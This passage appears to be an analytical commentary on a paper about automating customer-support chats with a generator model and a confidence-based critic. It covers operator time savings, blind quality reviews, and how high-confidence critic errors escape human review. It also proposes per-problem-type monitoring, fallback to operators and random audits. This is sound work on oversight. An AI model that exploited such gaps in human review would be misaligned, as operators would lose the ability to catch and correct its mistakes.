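(The paper gives the last change as 25% because it divides the saving by the new time.) The system completed 45% of sessions without an operator. If the remaining sessions had taken as long as before, operator time would have fallen by about 45%, so they probably took around 11% longer. That would make sense if the system was handling the easier sessions.

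The blind reviews found no statistically significant difference in how correctly cases were resolved. At 400 chats a day, a week of reviews should measure an average score to within about one point out of 100, so a large drop in quality is unlikely. However, the evaluators judge chats by the company's own procedures, which the model learned by imitating operators, so a mistake in the procedures themselves might not lower the score. The company also requires human approval for higher-risk actions, and the results don't show what would happen without it.

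Like a filter on code suggestions, the critic doesn't itself change what the generator writes. But with automation, operators see mostly the cases where the critic has low confidence, and the log contains no human decision on the steps where its confidence was high. If customers' problems change, the critic can be wrong about them with high confidence, and there will be no rejections to correct it.

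Borovkov and colleagues track customer satisfaction, returning customers and operators' corrections separately for each type of problem. If one of these measures crosses a limit, the system stops automating that type, goes back to asking operators, and retrains both models on their new decisions. Types with too few examples stay under human control. A developer could also continuously send operators a small random share of the cases where the system is confident, which would reveal some mistakes before customers come back.
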